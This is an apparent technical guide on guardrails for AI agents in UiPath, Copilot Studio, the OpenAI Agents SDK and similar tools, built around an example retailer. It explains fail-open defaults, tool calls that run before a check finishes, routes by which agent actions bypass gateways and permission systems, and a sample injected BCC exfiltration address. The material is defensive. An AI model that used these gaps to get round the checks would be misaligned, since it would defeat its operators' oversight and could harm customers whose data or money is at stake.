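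A rule on a tool's output acts after the tool has run. Filter can therefore keep another customer's address from the model after an order lookup, but a reviewer who rejects the result of a refund can't stop the payment. The retailer should put its refund rules on the tool's inputs.

UiPath's escalation also gives the reviewer more control than OpenAI's approval. The run pauses while UiPath creates a task in a review app, where the reviewer can change the flagged values before approving them. If the reviewer reduces $4,000 to $40, for example, the run continues with $40. A rejection ends the run, whereas OpenAI's SDK lets the agent continue after one. A UiPath agent whose refund is rejected therefore won't write the apology to the customer.

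Some UiPath guardrails check both before and after a step by default, so a reviewer can receive two tasks for one run if the guardrail escalates. UiPath's solution is to select only one stage. The retailer also has to install the review app, and UiPath warns against changing the structure of the data the app exchanges with the guardrail.

All of this depends on each builder remembering to add the guardrails. On 21 May, UiPath's *Automation Ops release notes* (2026) announced a public preview of centralized guardrails, which let an administrator set checks once for all agents of a given product. UiPath's *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies* describes ready-made checks on calls to the language model, covering harmful content, prompt injection, personal data and copied text or code. The personal-data check masks values in the prompt before the model receives it, and does not run on the model's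 response. It can therefore keep a card number from the model, but it can't detect a refund that is too large. A retailer would need the central checks to keep its agents consistent and its own tool rules to limit refunds. Changes to the central policy take five minutes to come into effect, so an agent that is sending the wrong emails could keep sending them in the meantime.

UiPath also has an LLM as Judge guardrail, which its *September 2026* (2026) release notes introduced as a preview on 7 September. To catch problems that fixed categories miss, the builder describes them in ordinary language and a model looks for them. The retailer could use this guardrail to find replies that promise compensation. Each check makes another model call, which costs money. The central guardrails check that call too, so an abusive complaint could trigger the harmful-content check while the judge is examining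 it.

### Copilot Studio's external check

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, another tool for building agents, can ask an outside security service to decide on each tool call. Microsoft lets the customer use Microsoft Defender, a product from another vendor, or a service that its own developers write. Copilot Studio sends the service:

- the user's latest message and recent chat history
- the results of earlier tools
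- a description of the proposed tool and the agent's reason for choosing it
- the values that the tool would receive
- identifiers for the agent, the user and the organisation

In Microsoft's sample request, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and an earlier tool call has returned the customer's address. The proposed email is addressed to the customer, but its BCC field also contains "hacker@evil.com". With this context, a service can compare the two tool calls and detect that the BCC address came from neither the user nor the lookup.

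The service replies with a decision to allow or block the call. The example below uses Microsoft's format with an invented reason for the retailer's refund.

```json
{
  "blockAction": true,
  "reasonCode": 204,
  "reason": "The refund exceeds the order total."
}
```

Only the first field is required. If its value is true, the agent stops and tells the user that it has blocked the message. The reply has no field for a corrected amount or a redacted note, so the service can't correct a call and let it continue.

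Because of this limit, a redaction rule can leave data unprotected. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, a manual for CrowdStrike's AIDR security service, explains that if a customer selects a redaction action, AIDR reports the problem but allows the call. If a retailer asked AIDR to redact card numbers, they would appear in AIDR's reports and also in the retailer's CRM. To keep them out of the CRM, the retailer would have to choose a blocking action instead.

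Copilot Studio sends AIDR the conversation and earlier results, but AIDR analyses only the tool's name and input values. It could recognise a forbidden address in the BCC field but would not compare it with the earlier lookup. Two services connected in the same way can therefore give different protection, so the retailer has to find out which fields its provider analyses.

Microsoft Defender blocks suspicious tool calls, notifies the user and creates an alert for the security team. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, it still blocks calls if the administrator hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, but the alerts don't appear in the Defender portal. A retailer's customers might then complain about a broken support agent before anyone at the company learns that Defender is blocking its calls.

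The retailer also has to send customers' messages to the security provider. In its launch announcement, Microsoft said that its own customers could not choose which data to share, and warned that a provider might process the data in another region. AIDR can log the latest message, the conversation and the tool's inputs, so a card number blocked from the CRM could still end up in a security log. AIDR also has a setting to log only metadata.

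Copilot Studio runs these checks only for agents in which a model chooses the tools. It skips them for its older "classic" agents, which follow topics and steps that a person has written.

### When the check itself fails

A check can break because a service is slow, a setting is wrong or a licence has expired. It fails open if the work continues anyway, and fails closed if the work stops. The products have different defaults.

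| Product | What happens when the check fails | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails package | By default, it reports no violation. A strict setting raises an error instead. (OpenAI) | Undated |
| ByteChef's masking step | It withholds the whole text. (ByteChef) | Undated |
| UiPath's ready-made guardrails | If the licence no longer includes them, the agent skips them and continues. (UiPath) | 19 December 2025 |
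| Copilot Studio at launch | After one second without a reply, the agent assumed approval. (Microsoft) | September 2025 |
| Copilot Studio's current setting | By default, the agent continues. An administrator can choose to block instead. (Microsoft) | Undated preview |

Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* reported the launch behaviour on 8 September 2025. Microsoft has since added a setting named "Set error behavior", which covers both late replies and errors, but the documentation is inconsistent. A note on the page that describes the setting still states that the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second, as does the guide for developers of security services. Neither the note nor the guide mentions the option to block.

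The notes probably predate the setting. CrowdStrike's manual supports this, saying that after one second Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator has configured. The retailer can check by selecting "Block the query" and connecting a test service that waits two seconds before replying. If the agent still runs the tool, the setting doesn't cover late replies.

The one-second limit also restricts which checks the service can run. A rule that compares two numbers will finish in time, but a check that calls a language model may not. Under the default setting, a check that takes 1.2 seconds gives no protection, because the agent has already continued by the time the result arrives.

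Administrators choose the setting for an environment or a group of environments, and Microsoft doesn't describe a way to set it for each tool. If the retailer wanted order lookups to continue during an outage while refunds stopped, it would probably have to put the refund agent in a separate environment.

OpenAI calls its package's default setting "fail-safe", although it lets text through unchecked when a check fails. OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. If a developer misspelled the name of the checking model, the guardrail would report no violation for every message, including those with card numbers. The package sets "tripwire_triggered" to false both when a check breaks and when the text is clean, so code that reads only this value can't distinguish the two cases. The strict setting, which OpenAI calls "fail-secure", would expose the mistake on the first run. OpenAI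 has since moved the package's documentation, so developers should confirm the default in the version they install.

A developer can also create a fail-open check by accident. OpenAI's TypeScript example of the homework guardrail reports a violation only if the checking model's answer contains the value "true", so it reports no violation if there is no answer. The Python version would raise an error in that case, because it tries to read a field from the missing answer. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable, and the same advice would suit a refund tool.

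If ByteChef's masking step fails, it replaces the text with a notice that masking failed and adds a field named "guardrail.sanitizeWithheld" to the step's output. If the failure happens before the model call, ByteChef doesn't call the model. The surrounding workflow still continues, so, as with ByteChef's refusal messages, the builder needs a condition that checks for this field before later steps use the text.

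UiPath's case differs because the check can stop without a malfunction. The retailer might move to a cheaper plan and lose its right to the personal-data guardrail. Its agents would keep running without the check, with no failed run to alert anyone.

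## Actions that run before the check finishes or never reach it: evidence from code and measurement

A guardrail step can detect a problem correctly and still fail to stop the action, because the action may finish before the check does or take a route that has no check. The first problem has been publicly documented in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which by default starts an input guardrail and the agent at the same time. The retailer's agent may already be writing to the CRM while the guardrail is still examining a customer's email.

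### How the Agents SDK got a blocking mode

*Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025), posted on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes the SDK's code, pointed out that an early version, 0.0.7, ran the guardrail alongside the agent's first step. If a guardrail forbids deleting files and the agent has a tool that deletes them, the file may be gone by the time the guardrail recognises the forbidden request. rach submitted a pull request, a proposed code change, to make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish.

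An OpenAI maintainer closed it three days later, writing that the behaviour was intended and that developers who wanted the check to finish first could run it in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked why, the reason given was latency: if the guardrail finds nothing, the agent has already made progress. This is a good argument for an agent that spends its first seconds reading and drafting, because little is lost by abandoning a draft, but a poor one for an agent that might begin by issuing a refund.

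*Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, a later report by adeelmc, describes a worse problem. In version 0.1.0, the guardrail raised its error as it should, but OpenAI's trace of the run showed tools executing afterwards. Issue 889 had already described a similar problem. These reports don't show how often it happened, but they point to a separate fault. The parallel default explains why a tool can run before the guardrail finishes, but a tool that runs after the guardrail has raised its error means that the SDK didn't cancel the agent's work.

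Developers proposed two remedies in 2025. Pull request 1914 would have made every input guardrail finish before the agent started. Pull request 1986, from October, kept the parallel default and added a `run_in_parallel` setting that developers can turn off to get a blocking check. An automated review of its draft found that in streaming runs, where the SDK passes on the model's output piece by piece, a blocking check that found a violation did not stop the agent's first turn.

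OpenAI adopted the setting. RVV-karma (2025), who wrote a description of it for the documentation that November, expected it in a 0.5.x release. The notes for version 0.5.0 on NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, don't list it, so it probably arrived in a later one. OpenAI's Python documentation now describes both modes. If an input fails the check under the parallel default, the agent may have run tools before the SDK cancels it, whereas in blocking mode the agent never starts.

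The input guardrail example in OpenAI's JavaScript documentation turns parallel running off, so the check finishes before the agent starts. The Python example leaves the setting out, so the check runs in parallel with the agent. A retailer that followed these examples when moving its agent from JavaScript to Python could lose that protection without changing any of its rules.

Output guardrails have no such setting because they always run after the agent and all its tool calls have finished. If the retailer's agent sends replies through an email tool, an output guardrail checks the agent's final message after the customer's email has been sent.

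### Later fixes

Adding the setting did not end the problem. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, from 2026, lists a fix that cancels the model's task when a parallel guardrail finds a violation, which is close to what adeelmc had asked for. The same release made the SDK run each ordinary Python function used as a tool on a separate thread, a line of execution that Python cannot forcibly stop from outside. If the retailer's CRM tool is such a function and has begun its write, the write will finish even if the agent is cancelled, and the agent won't receive the confirmation.

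NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists another fix, which stops tools in a streamed run after a "known" guardrail violation. The word "known" suggests that the fix applies once the guardrail has returned a result, in which case a tool could still run before then. It's unclear from the title whether the fault affected blocking checks, parallel checks or both.

The JavaScript edition had a similar problem. According to NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13*, non-streaming runs now wait for parallel input guardrails before "resolving" a turn. If resolving a turn includes running the tools that the model requested, those tools can no longer run before the guardrails finish in non-streaming runs. OpenAI's JavaScript documentation still warns that tools may run first, so developers should assume this is true until they have tested it.

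OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* describes the SDK as still evolving rapidly, and the Python package has since reached version 0.26.0, so the documentation for one version is limited evidence of how another behaves. A developer can get better evidence from a short test. The developer writes a guardrail that waits five seconds and then always reports a violation, and instructs the agent to immediately call its only tool, a harmless one that adds a row to a test spreadsheet. In parallel mode, a row will probably appear. If a row appears in blocking mode, the protection doesn't work in that version. The developer should run the test with streaming on and off, because streaming and non-streaming runs have had different faults.

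The five-second wait matters because a parallel check runs alongside the action, and either can finish first. Without the wait, a fast guardrail might always finish before the action on the developer's computer but finish too late when the checking model is busy and responds slowly.

### A worked timeline

Suppose the guardrail takes 800 milliseconds (ms) to check an email, the model takes 500 ms to request a CRM write, and the write takes 100 ms. These times are invented. With a parallel check, everything starts at zero:

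- At 500 ms, the agent starts writing the case note.
- At 600 ms, the CRM has stored it.
- At 800 ms, the guardrail reports a violation and the SDK stops the agent.

The stop signal arrives 200 ms after the write has finished. Even if the retailer cut the check to 550 ms, the signal would arrive during the write, which the CRM might well complete anyway.

With a blocking check, the agent doesn't start until 800 ms. If the email fails the check, the agent never calls the model or writes a case note. If it passes, the write starts at 1,300 ms and finishes at 1,400 ms, so the check adds its full 800 ms to the run.

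In an intermediate arrangement, the guardrail and the model start together, but the software holds any tool call until the guardrail has finished. The model's tool call is ready at 500 ms and waits another 300 ms.

| Arrangement | Email that fails the check | Clean email: write finishes | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel check | Case note stored at 600 ms | 600 ms | None |
| Parallel with the model, tools held | Model call wasted, nothing stored | 900 ms | 300 ms |
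| Blocking check | Nothing started | 1,400 ms | 800 ms |

Holding the tools wastes a model call on each rejected email, but it prevents the write at less than half the delay. A developer could build this by making the CRM tool wait for the guardrail's result. DEENUU1 (2026) proposes something similar for Pydantic AI, another library for building agents. Its optional parallel mode runs the guardrail alongside the model request and cancels the request if the guardrail finds a violation first. If the model finishes first, the tools wait only if the library holds the model's answer until the guardrail finishes. The proposal makes blocking the default, the opposite of OpenAI's default.

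If the retailer receives 1,000 complaints and 999 are clean, a blocking check adds about 13 minutes of waiting in total, but no customer waits more than 0.8 seconds longer. Nobody would notice that delay in an email, but it is a noticeable pause in live chat or a phone call. OpenAI advises blocking when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel checks when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work. An agent that can issue refunds belongs in the first group even if its customers are impatient, because a refund to the wrong account is worse than wasted work.

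A parallel check is safer when the agent takes several steps before changing anything. If the retailer's agent first looks up the order and then calls the model again, it may not request the write until 1,500 ms, well after the check has finished. But the model chooses which tools to call and when, and it might skip the lookup if the email already contains the order details.

Running the checks in parallel only with each other can reduce the delay without this risk. For example, three blocking checks that take 800, 300 and 200 ms delay the agent by 1,300 ms if they run in sequence, but by 800 ms if they run in parallel. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for checks that don't depend on each other ("rails" is NVIDIA's word for checks), and warns of errors when checks change the text. If one check masks card numbers while another masks passwords, and both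 start from the original email, the last to finish may restore a value the other had masked. Checks that rewrite text should therefore run in sequence. They also have to finish before the model starts, because otherwise it could receive the unmasked card number.

### The same fault in ordinary workflows

A fixed workflow has no agent that can act before the guardrail finishes, but its builder can create the same problem, most simply by placing a write before the check. Many workflows begin by logging whatever arrived, so the retailer might save each customer's email to the CRM right after the trigger and run the guardrail only after the model has drafted its reply. Any card number in the email is then in the CRM before the guardrail starts. The first write also tends to contain the least processed text. The retailer could log only the order number and time at first, and save the rest after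 the check.

An unchecked action can be hard to notice when a workflow has parallel branches. For example, the workflow may split after the model's step, with one branch checking the draft and emailing it while the other writes the case note. The diagram shows a guardrail, but the second branch doesn't wait for it. If the note must not be written until the draft passes the check, the guardrail has to come before the split, or the branches have to join after the check and before either one sends or writes anything.

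Some software can cancel one branch when another fails. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a developer posting as gui asked how to immediately stop a group of agents running alongside a guardrail in LangGraph, a library that represents an agent as a graph of connected steps. The reply was to raise an exception in the guardrail's step, because LangGraph then cancels every branch still in progress. A guardrail that only returned "violation found" would not trigger this. Cancellation also does not undo a note that a branch has already written.

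In a batch, an error from the guardrail can also block clean items. A nightly run might go through 100 complaints, checking each one and writing its note to the CRM before moving to the next. If the guardrail finds a card number in item 40 and raises an error that stops the run, the CRM has notes for the first 39 complaints but none for the other 61, although 60 of those may be clean.

The retailer could instead check all 100 drafts before writing any to the CRM. A violation would then leave the CRM unchanged, but one failed draft would hold up the other 99. For independent complaints, it makes more sense to send item 40 to a person and continue with item 41, which n8n's Fail branch allows. Checking everything first is better when the items depend on each other, such as the two halves of a transfer between accounts.

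If someone corrects item 40 and restarts the batch from the beginning, the workflow writes the first 39 notes again. Duplicate notes are a nuisance, but if the loop also issues refunds, 39 customers may receive two. An idempotency key, which lets the receiving service ignore a repeated request, can prevent the second refund. Comparing the text of the notes won't reliably identify duplicates, because the language model may word them differently the second time.

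A retry can also defeat the guardrail. If the guardrail blocks by raising an error, a workflow that retries failed steps automatically may treat the block like a dropped connection and try again. A language model, unlike a keyword rule, may then give a different verdict on the same text. Suppose a detector catches a forbidden promise 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A single attempt lets the promise through 10% of the time, but with up to three attempts the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Repeated verdicts on identical text are probably not independent, which would make the increase smaller, but they may be closer to independent if the model also writes a new draft each time. The workflow should retry a check only when it malfunctions, not when it finds a violation.

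### Text that the recipient has already read

Live chat usually shows a reply while the model is still writing it, so a sentence can reach the customer before the check has finished. OpenAI's separate Guardrails package offers two modes, described in OpenAI's *Examples*. "Streaming (fast)" shows output while the guardrails run, and "Blocking (slow)" validates the whole reply before showing it.

Suppose a reply takes six seconds to write and 0.8 seconds to check. With blocking, the customer sees nothing for 6.8 seconds. With streaming, the customer starts reading almost at once and may have read "we will refund you $4,000" by the third second. The chat window can remove that sentence when the check fails, but the customer may have taken a screenshot and may reasonably expect the money.

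The retailer could check each sentence before showing it. If the first sentence takes one second to write, the customer sees it after 1.8 seconds. But the detector then checks each sentence with little or no context, so it can miss a promise that spans two sentences ("We can offer a full refund. We'll add $3,960 for the trouble."). The retailer could include the earlier sentences in each check, but the customer has already read them by then. For replies about money, it is probably worth waiting until the whole reply has been checked. Email avoids the problem if the workflow sends the message only after the complete text has passed.

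### Actions that never reach a check

Changing the order of steps helps only if the action passes through the check. An agent that can run programs or open network connections can change a system without using the tool calls that its guardrails cover. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure how many of an agent's actions a given control examines. They listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can lead to an effect, and eight options for where a company might put a control, including "no control".

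For each route and placement, the researchers worked out whether the control would check the action, the action would bypass the control, or something else would prevent the action, such as a network rule that blocks unapproved connections. Some answers depend on how a company connects its systems. To compile the routes, the researchers and two AI models each proposed a list and reviewed the others' lists until they agreed. The final list is a judgement and may be incomplete.

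They then tested each placement by replaying the same 15 actions, with no language model choosing them, so that the runs were comparable. Before each run, the software attempted one forbidden action and started the run only if the control refused it and recorded the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one with poor coverage.

The researchers checked each control's log against a sensor that recorded activity in the kernel, the part of the operating system that handles file access, network connections and starting programs. If a control reported that it had denied an action, they confirmed that the sensor had recorded no trace of it. If the sensor recorded an action with no matching decision by the control, they counted it as a bypass.

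The table sets the analysis beside the test. A gateway is a separate program through which the agent's tool traffic passes.

| Placement of the control | Routes checked, by analysis (of 15) | Actions checked in the test (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for tool calls sent over the web protocol HTTP | 1 | HTTP tool calls only |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | HTTP tool calls only; 2 network actions prevented |
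| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and 1 prevented | All 7 tool calls |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Policy engine inside the agent software | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 7, none of them tool calls |

Five of the 15 routes bypass every placement above the kernel, so combining those placements doesn't catch them. These routes are direct operations by the agent's software, work passed to a helper program on the same machine, tasks left for another service to run later, processes that continue after the tool call has ended, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. In the test, the permission system plus a gateway checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting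 programs and reading stored credentials.

By analysis, a control in the kernel can cover 13 routes. In the test, the kernel-level control, ActPlane, checked only seven of the 15 actions. The eight it missed included all seven tool calls, although the analysis says that a kernel control can check tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues explain that a kernel control detects only the events its developers chose to watch. The figure of 13 therefore describes what a kernel control could cover, and a company choosing one needs the figure for the specific product. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested.

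The seven actions that ActPlane checked were among the eight that the other placements missed. If the two sets of results can be added together, ActPlane and a permission system would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, missing one network action. No run tested this combination, but the calculation supports the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers.

The evidence is thinner than it may appear from the table. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the entries for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. Five routes escape every placement above the kernel, and the test covered one of them, the direct operations. The description of that route is also inconsistent. In one passage the operation has no tool request for a control to inspect, and in another a tool call exists. If there is a call, a permission system might check the request but miss the operation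 that follows, and whether that counts as a bypass depends partly on the definition.

"Checked" also doesn't mean that the control judged the action correctly. A gateway that examined a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle and allowed it would still score 100% on coverage. The kernel can record that the agent's machine connected to the payment service, but it doesn't record the contents of the request, so refunds of $40 and $4,000 look the same in its records.

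The number of routes depends largely on what the retailer lets the agent do. An agent that can only call three tools over HTTP, all through one gateway, has one route for making changes, and even the simplest gateway covers it. Giving it a shell for convenience opens several more. If the agent needs a shell, the retailer can block direct network access and keep the CRM and payment passwords in the gateway, out of the agent's reach. A program the agent starts might still find a way to connect to the CRM, but it would have no password to log in with.

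## From a detector score to a decision: the theory of thresholds

A detector that covers the right action and finishes in time still only returns a result, and the retailer has to decide which results should stop an email. That decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking a harmless reply delays a customer and uses an employee's time. Sending a reply that contains someone else's card number can do far more harm, so it can make sense to stop a reply even when it is probably harmless.

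### Weighing a wrong block against a missed violation

Let p be the probability that a reply contains a violation, C_false the cost of blocking a harmless reply, and C_miss the cost of sending a violation. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Sending the reply then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when:

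(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the workflow should block when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose, for illustration, that blocking a harmless reply costs $5 and missing a violation costs $200. The workflow should then block any reply whose chance of containing a violation is above 5/205, or about 2.4%. At a 3% chance, sending the reply costs $6 on average (3% of $200), while blocking it costs $4.85 (97% of $5).

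Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this rule and gave a similar example in which a bank rationally refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the retailer can set it by estimating that a miss is about 40 times as bad as a wrong block. If ByteChef's scores were true probabilities, its default threshold of 0.7 would suit only a company that loses more than twice as much from a wrong block as from a miss.

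Even a correct block has a cost, because the customer still waits and an employee still has to write a new reply. If that also costs $5, the threshold rises slightly, to 2.5%. Elkan warned against counting such costs in one case and forgetting them in another. His example was German loan data that included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash either way.

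### Adding a reviewer

Escalation gives the workflow a third option. Suppose a review costs $2 and the reviewer is always right. The three expected costs are:

- Pass: 200p
- Review: 2
- Block: 5(1 − p)

Passing is cheaper than review when 200p < 2, which means p is below 1%. Blocking is cheaper than review when 5(1 − p) < 2, which means p is above 60%. The workflow should therefore pass replies below 1%, block those above 60%, and send the rest to a reviewer.

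For a review cost of r, the review band runs from r / C_miss to 1 − r / C_false. At the 2.4% threshold, passing and blocking both cost about $4.88, so if a review costs more than that, it is never the cheapest option and the band disappears.

The idea comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, where the machine declines to identify a character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and described the case in which every error costs the same and a rejection costs less. If the retailer's two kinds of mistake each cost $5, its review band would run from 40% to 60%. The actual band starts at 1% because a missed violation is so expensive. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model to Chow's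 1970 paper, but the 1957 paper already assigned a cost to rejection.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer approves 10% of real violations and rejects 5% of harmless replies. The expected cost of a review becomes:

2 + (0.10 × 200)p + (0.05 × 5)(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 200p gives a lower bound of about 1.2%, and setting it equal to 5(1 − p) gives an upper bound. The lower bound barely changes, but the upper bound falls from 60% to about 11%. For a reply with a 30% chance of containing a violation, the expected cost is $2 with a perfect reviewer, about $8.20 with this one, and $3.50 if the reply is blocked. A retailer with overworked reviewers should therefore send them fewer suspicious replies and block more automatically.

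A case with a low score may also need review. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones, which differ too much from the training data for the model to judge reliably. A detector trained on English might give a French complaint a score near zero, well below the review band. The retailer needs a separate rule that sends text in unsupported languages to a person.

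### Is the score a probability?

These calculations work only if p is a real probability. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often violations occur, so that 80% of replies with a score of 0.8 contain one. The retailer also has to check what the score refers to. If a detector returns "safe" with a confidence of 0.95, the probability of a violation is 5%, which falls in the review band.

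When a language model states its confidence, it generates the number as text, and that number may not match how often the model is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for their confidence on several kinds of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was about 10%.

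A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. The two best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did about as well as a human volunteer. Five did worse than they would have done by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

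Models built to detect harmful content have the same problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine and found that they tended to be overconfident. The researchers grouped predictions by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Even the best model for checking responses had an average gap of 11 percentage points, which is too large for a retailer whose review band starts at 1%.

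Using the same model to write and check a reply may make matters worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six models were more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence, so the retailer could try presenting its drafts that way.

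Some detectors return too few distinct scores for fine adjustment of the threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email in a large collection was phishing. It returned only 11 distinct values, with none between 0.3 and 0.7, so moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 would change no decision. By contrast, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guardrail that, instead of writing out a verdict, calculates a probability of harm with a formula that allows intermediate values.

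The retailer can replace the scores with measured frequencies by labeling a sample of its own replies and calculating what share of those at each score contain a violation. But if violations are rare, 1,000 replies may contain only five. Mathematical rescaling doesn't fix coarse scores either, because it can't separate emails that share a score. Bista and colleagues found that two standard rescaling methods therefore changed none of the decisions based on the language models' scores.

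The researchers instead set the threshold using only legitimate emails, which are easier to collect. With 2,000 such emails and a target of at most 1% false positives, the method flags a new email only if no more than 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high. This controls false positives as long as future legitimate emails resemble the sample. It doesn't control misses or take costs into account, so the retailer still has to check how many violations get through. With GPT-4o, the method missed so many unwanted emails that the researchers rejected the detector for this use.

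A threshold can also stop working when the model behind the detector changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a case in which a threshold set for 1% false positives produced 15% after a model update, although the detector still ranked harmful texts above harmless ones almost as well as before. New kinds of text can have a similar effect. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail tuned to decide about 80% of cases and defer the rest. Without special training for calibration, it decided only 34% to 42% on three new test sets, so a retailer that had planned to review 20% of its replies would have to review about 60%.

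Calibration errors also weaken the case for a single review rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The retailer could set one threshold for card numbers and another for abusive language, based on the errors it finds in each category.

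### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the retailer's workflows produce 10,000 outputs a day, and 0.5% of them contain a violation. The detector catches 90% of violations (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

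Only 45 of the 244 alarms are real, so the detector's precision is about 18%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 20%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 31%, because harmless outputs are much more common than harmful ones.

The detector is still worth using. Without it, 50 violations at $200 each would cost $10,000 a day. If the workflow blocks everything the detector flags, the five misses cost $1,000 and the 199 wrong blocks cost $995, for a total of $1,995. Sending all 244 flagged outputs to a perfect reviewer replaces the $995 with $488 and reduces the total to $1,488. The review band leads to the same decision, because a flagged output has an 18% chance of containing a violation and an unflagged one about 0.05%. The retailer can therefore use the cost rule even with a detector that returns only pass or fail, if it has measured the detector's error rates on its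 own data.

The reviewers also need enough time and attention. At three minutes each, 244 reviews take about 12 hours of work a day, most of it spent on harmless text. Axelsson described the same problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system when half its alarms were false.

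A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the share of violations in its test data. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the calculated precision of one prompt-injection detector falls from 89% when one text in ten is an attack to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. The retailer should ask for the recall and false-positive rate, and then apply its own rate of violations. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula, where v is the share of outputs with a violation:

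precision = (v × recall) / (v × recall + (1 − v) × false-positive rate)

A calibrated score needs a similar correction. Suppose a vendor calibrated its detector on texts that were half violations, and the detector gives a reply a score of 0.9. In the vendor's data, the odds of a violation at that score are 9 to 1. The retailer's outputs contain one violation for every 199 harmless texts, instead of one for every one, so the odds fall to 9 to 199, a probability of about 4.3%. The retailer should review this reply, although it would have blocked it based on the original score. Elkan proved the general formula, which assumes that only the proportion of violations has changed, and that violations and harmless texts each look the same as before.

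### Combining several checks

Each added detector can produce more false alarms. Suppose the retailer runs five independent checks, each with a 2% false-positive rate, and stops an output if any of them flags it. A harmless output passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the workflow stops about 9.6% of harmless outputs, which is 956 a day instead of the 199 that one check would stop.

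Real checks are rarely independent. One detector might flag an oddly formatted order number as a card number, and another might flag it as a password. If each of the five checks has a 2% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can range from 2%, when they all wrongly flag the same outputs, to 10%, when their false alarms never overlap.

Overlap between detectors' errors is more dangerous when those errors are missed violations. Two detectors that each miss 10% of card numbers would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. If both miss the same card numbers, the second adds no protection.

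Language models are particularly likely to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or related. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These studies used exam questions and forecasts, not guardrails, so two detectors could share more or fewer errors than these models did.

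The retailer can measure it by running all its checks on the same labelled outputs, then counting the harmless ones that at least one check flags and the violations that every check misses. A text pattern and a language model will probably complement each other better than two language models, because they work in different ways.

### Different thresholds for different actions

The cost of an error depends on what the workflow does next. If an employee edits a draft note before saving it, they may notice a stray card number. A wrong value in the orders database can trigger a payment, and the retailer can't take back an email once the customer has read it. The table uses invented costs and assumes that a review costs $2 and the reviewer is always right.

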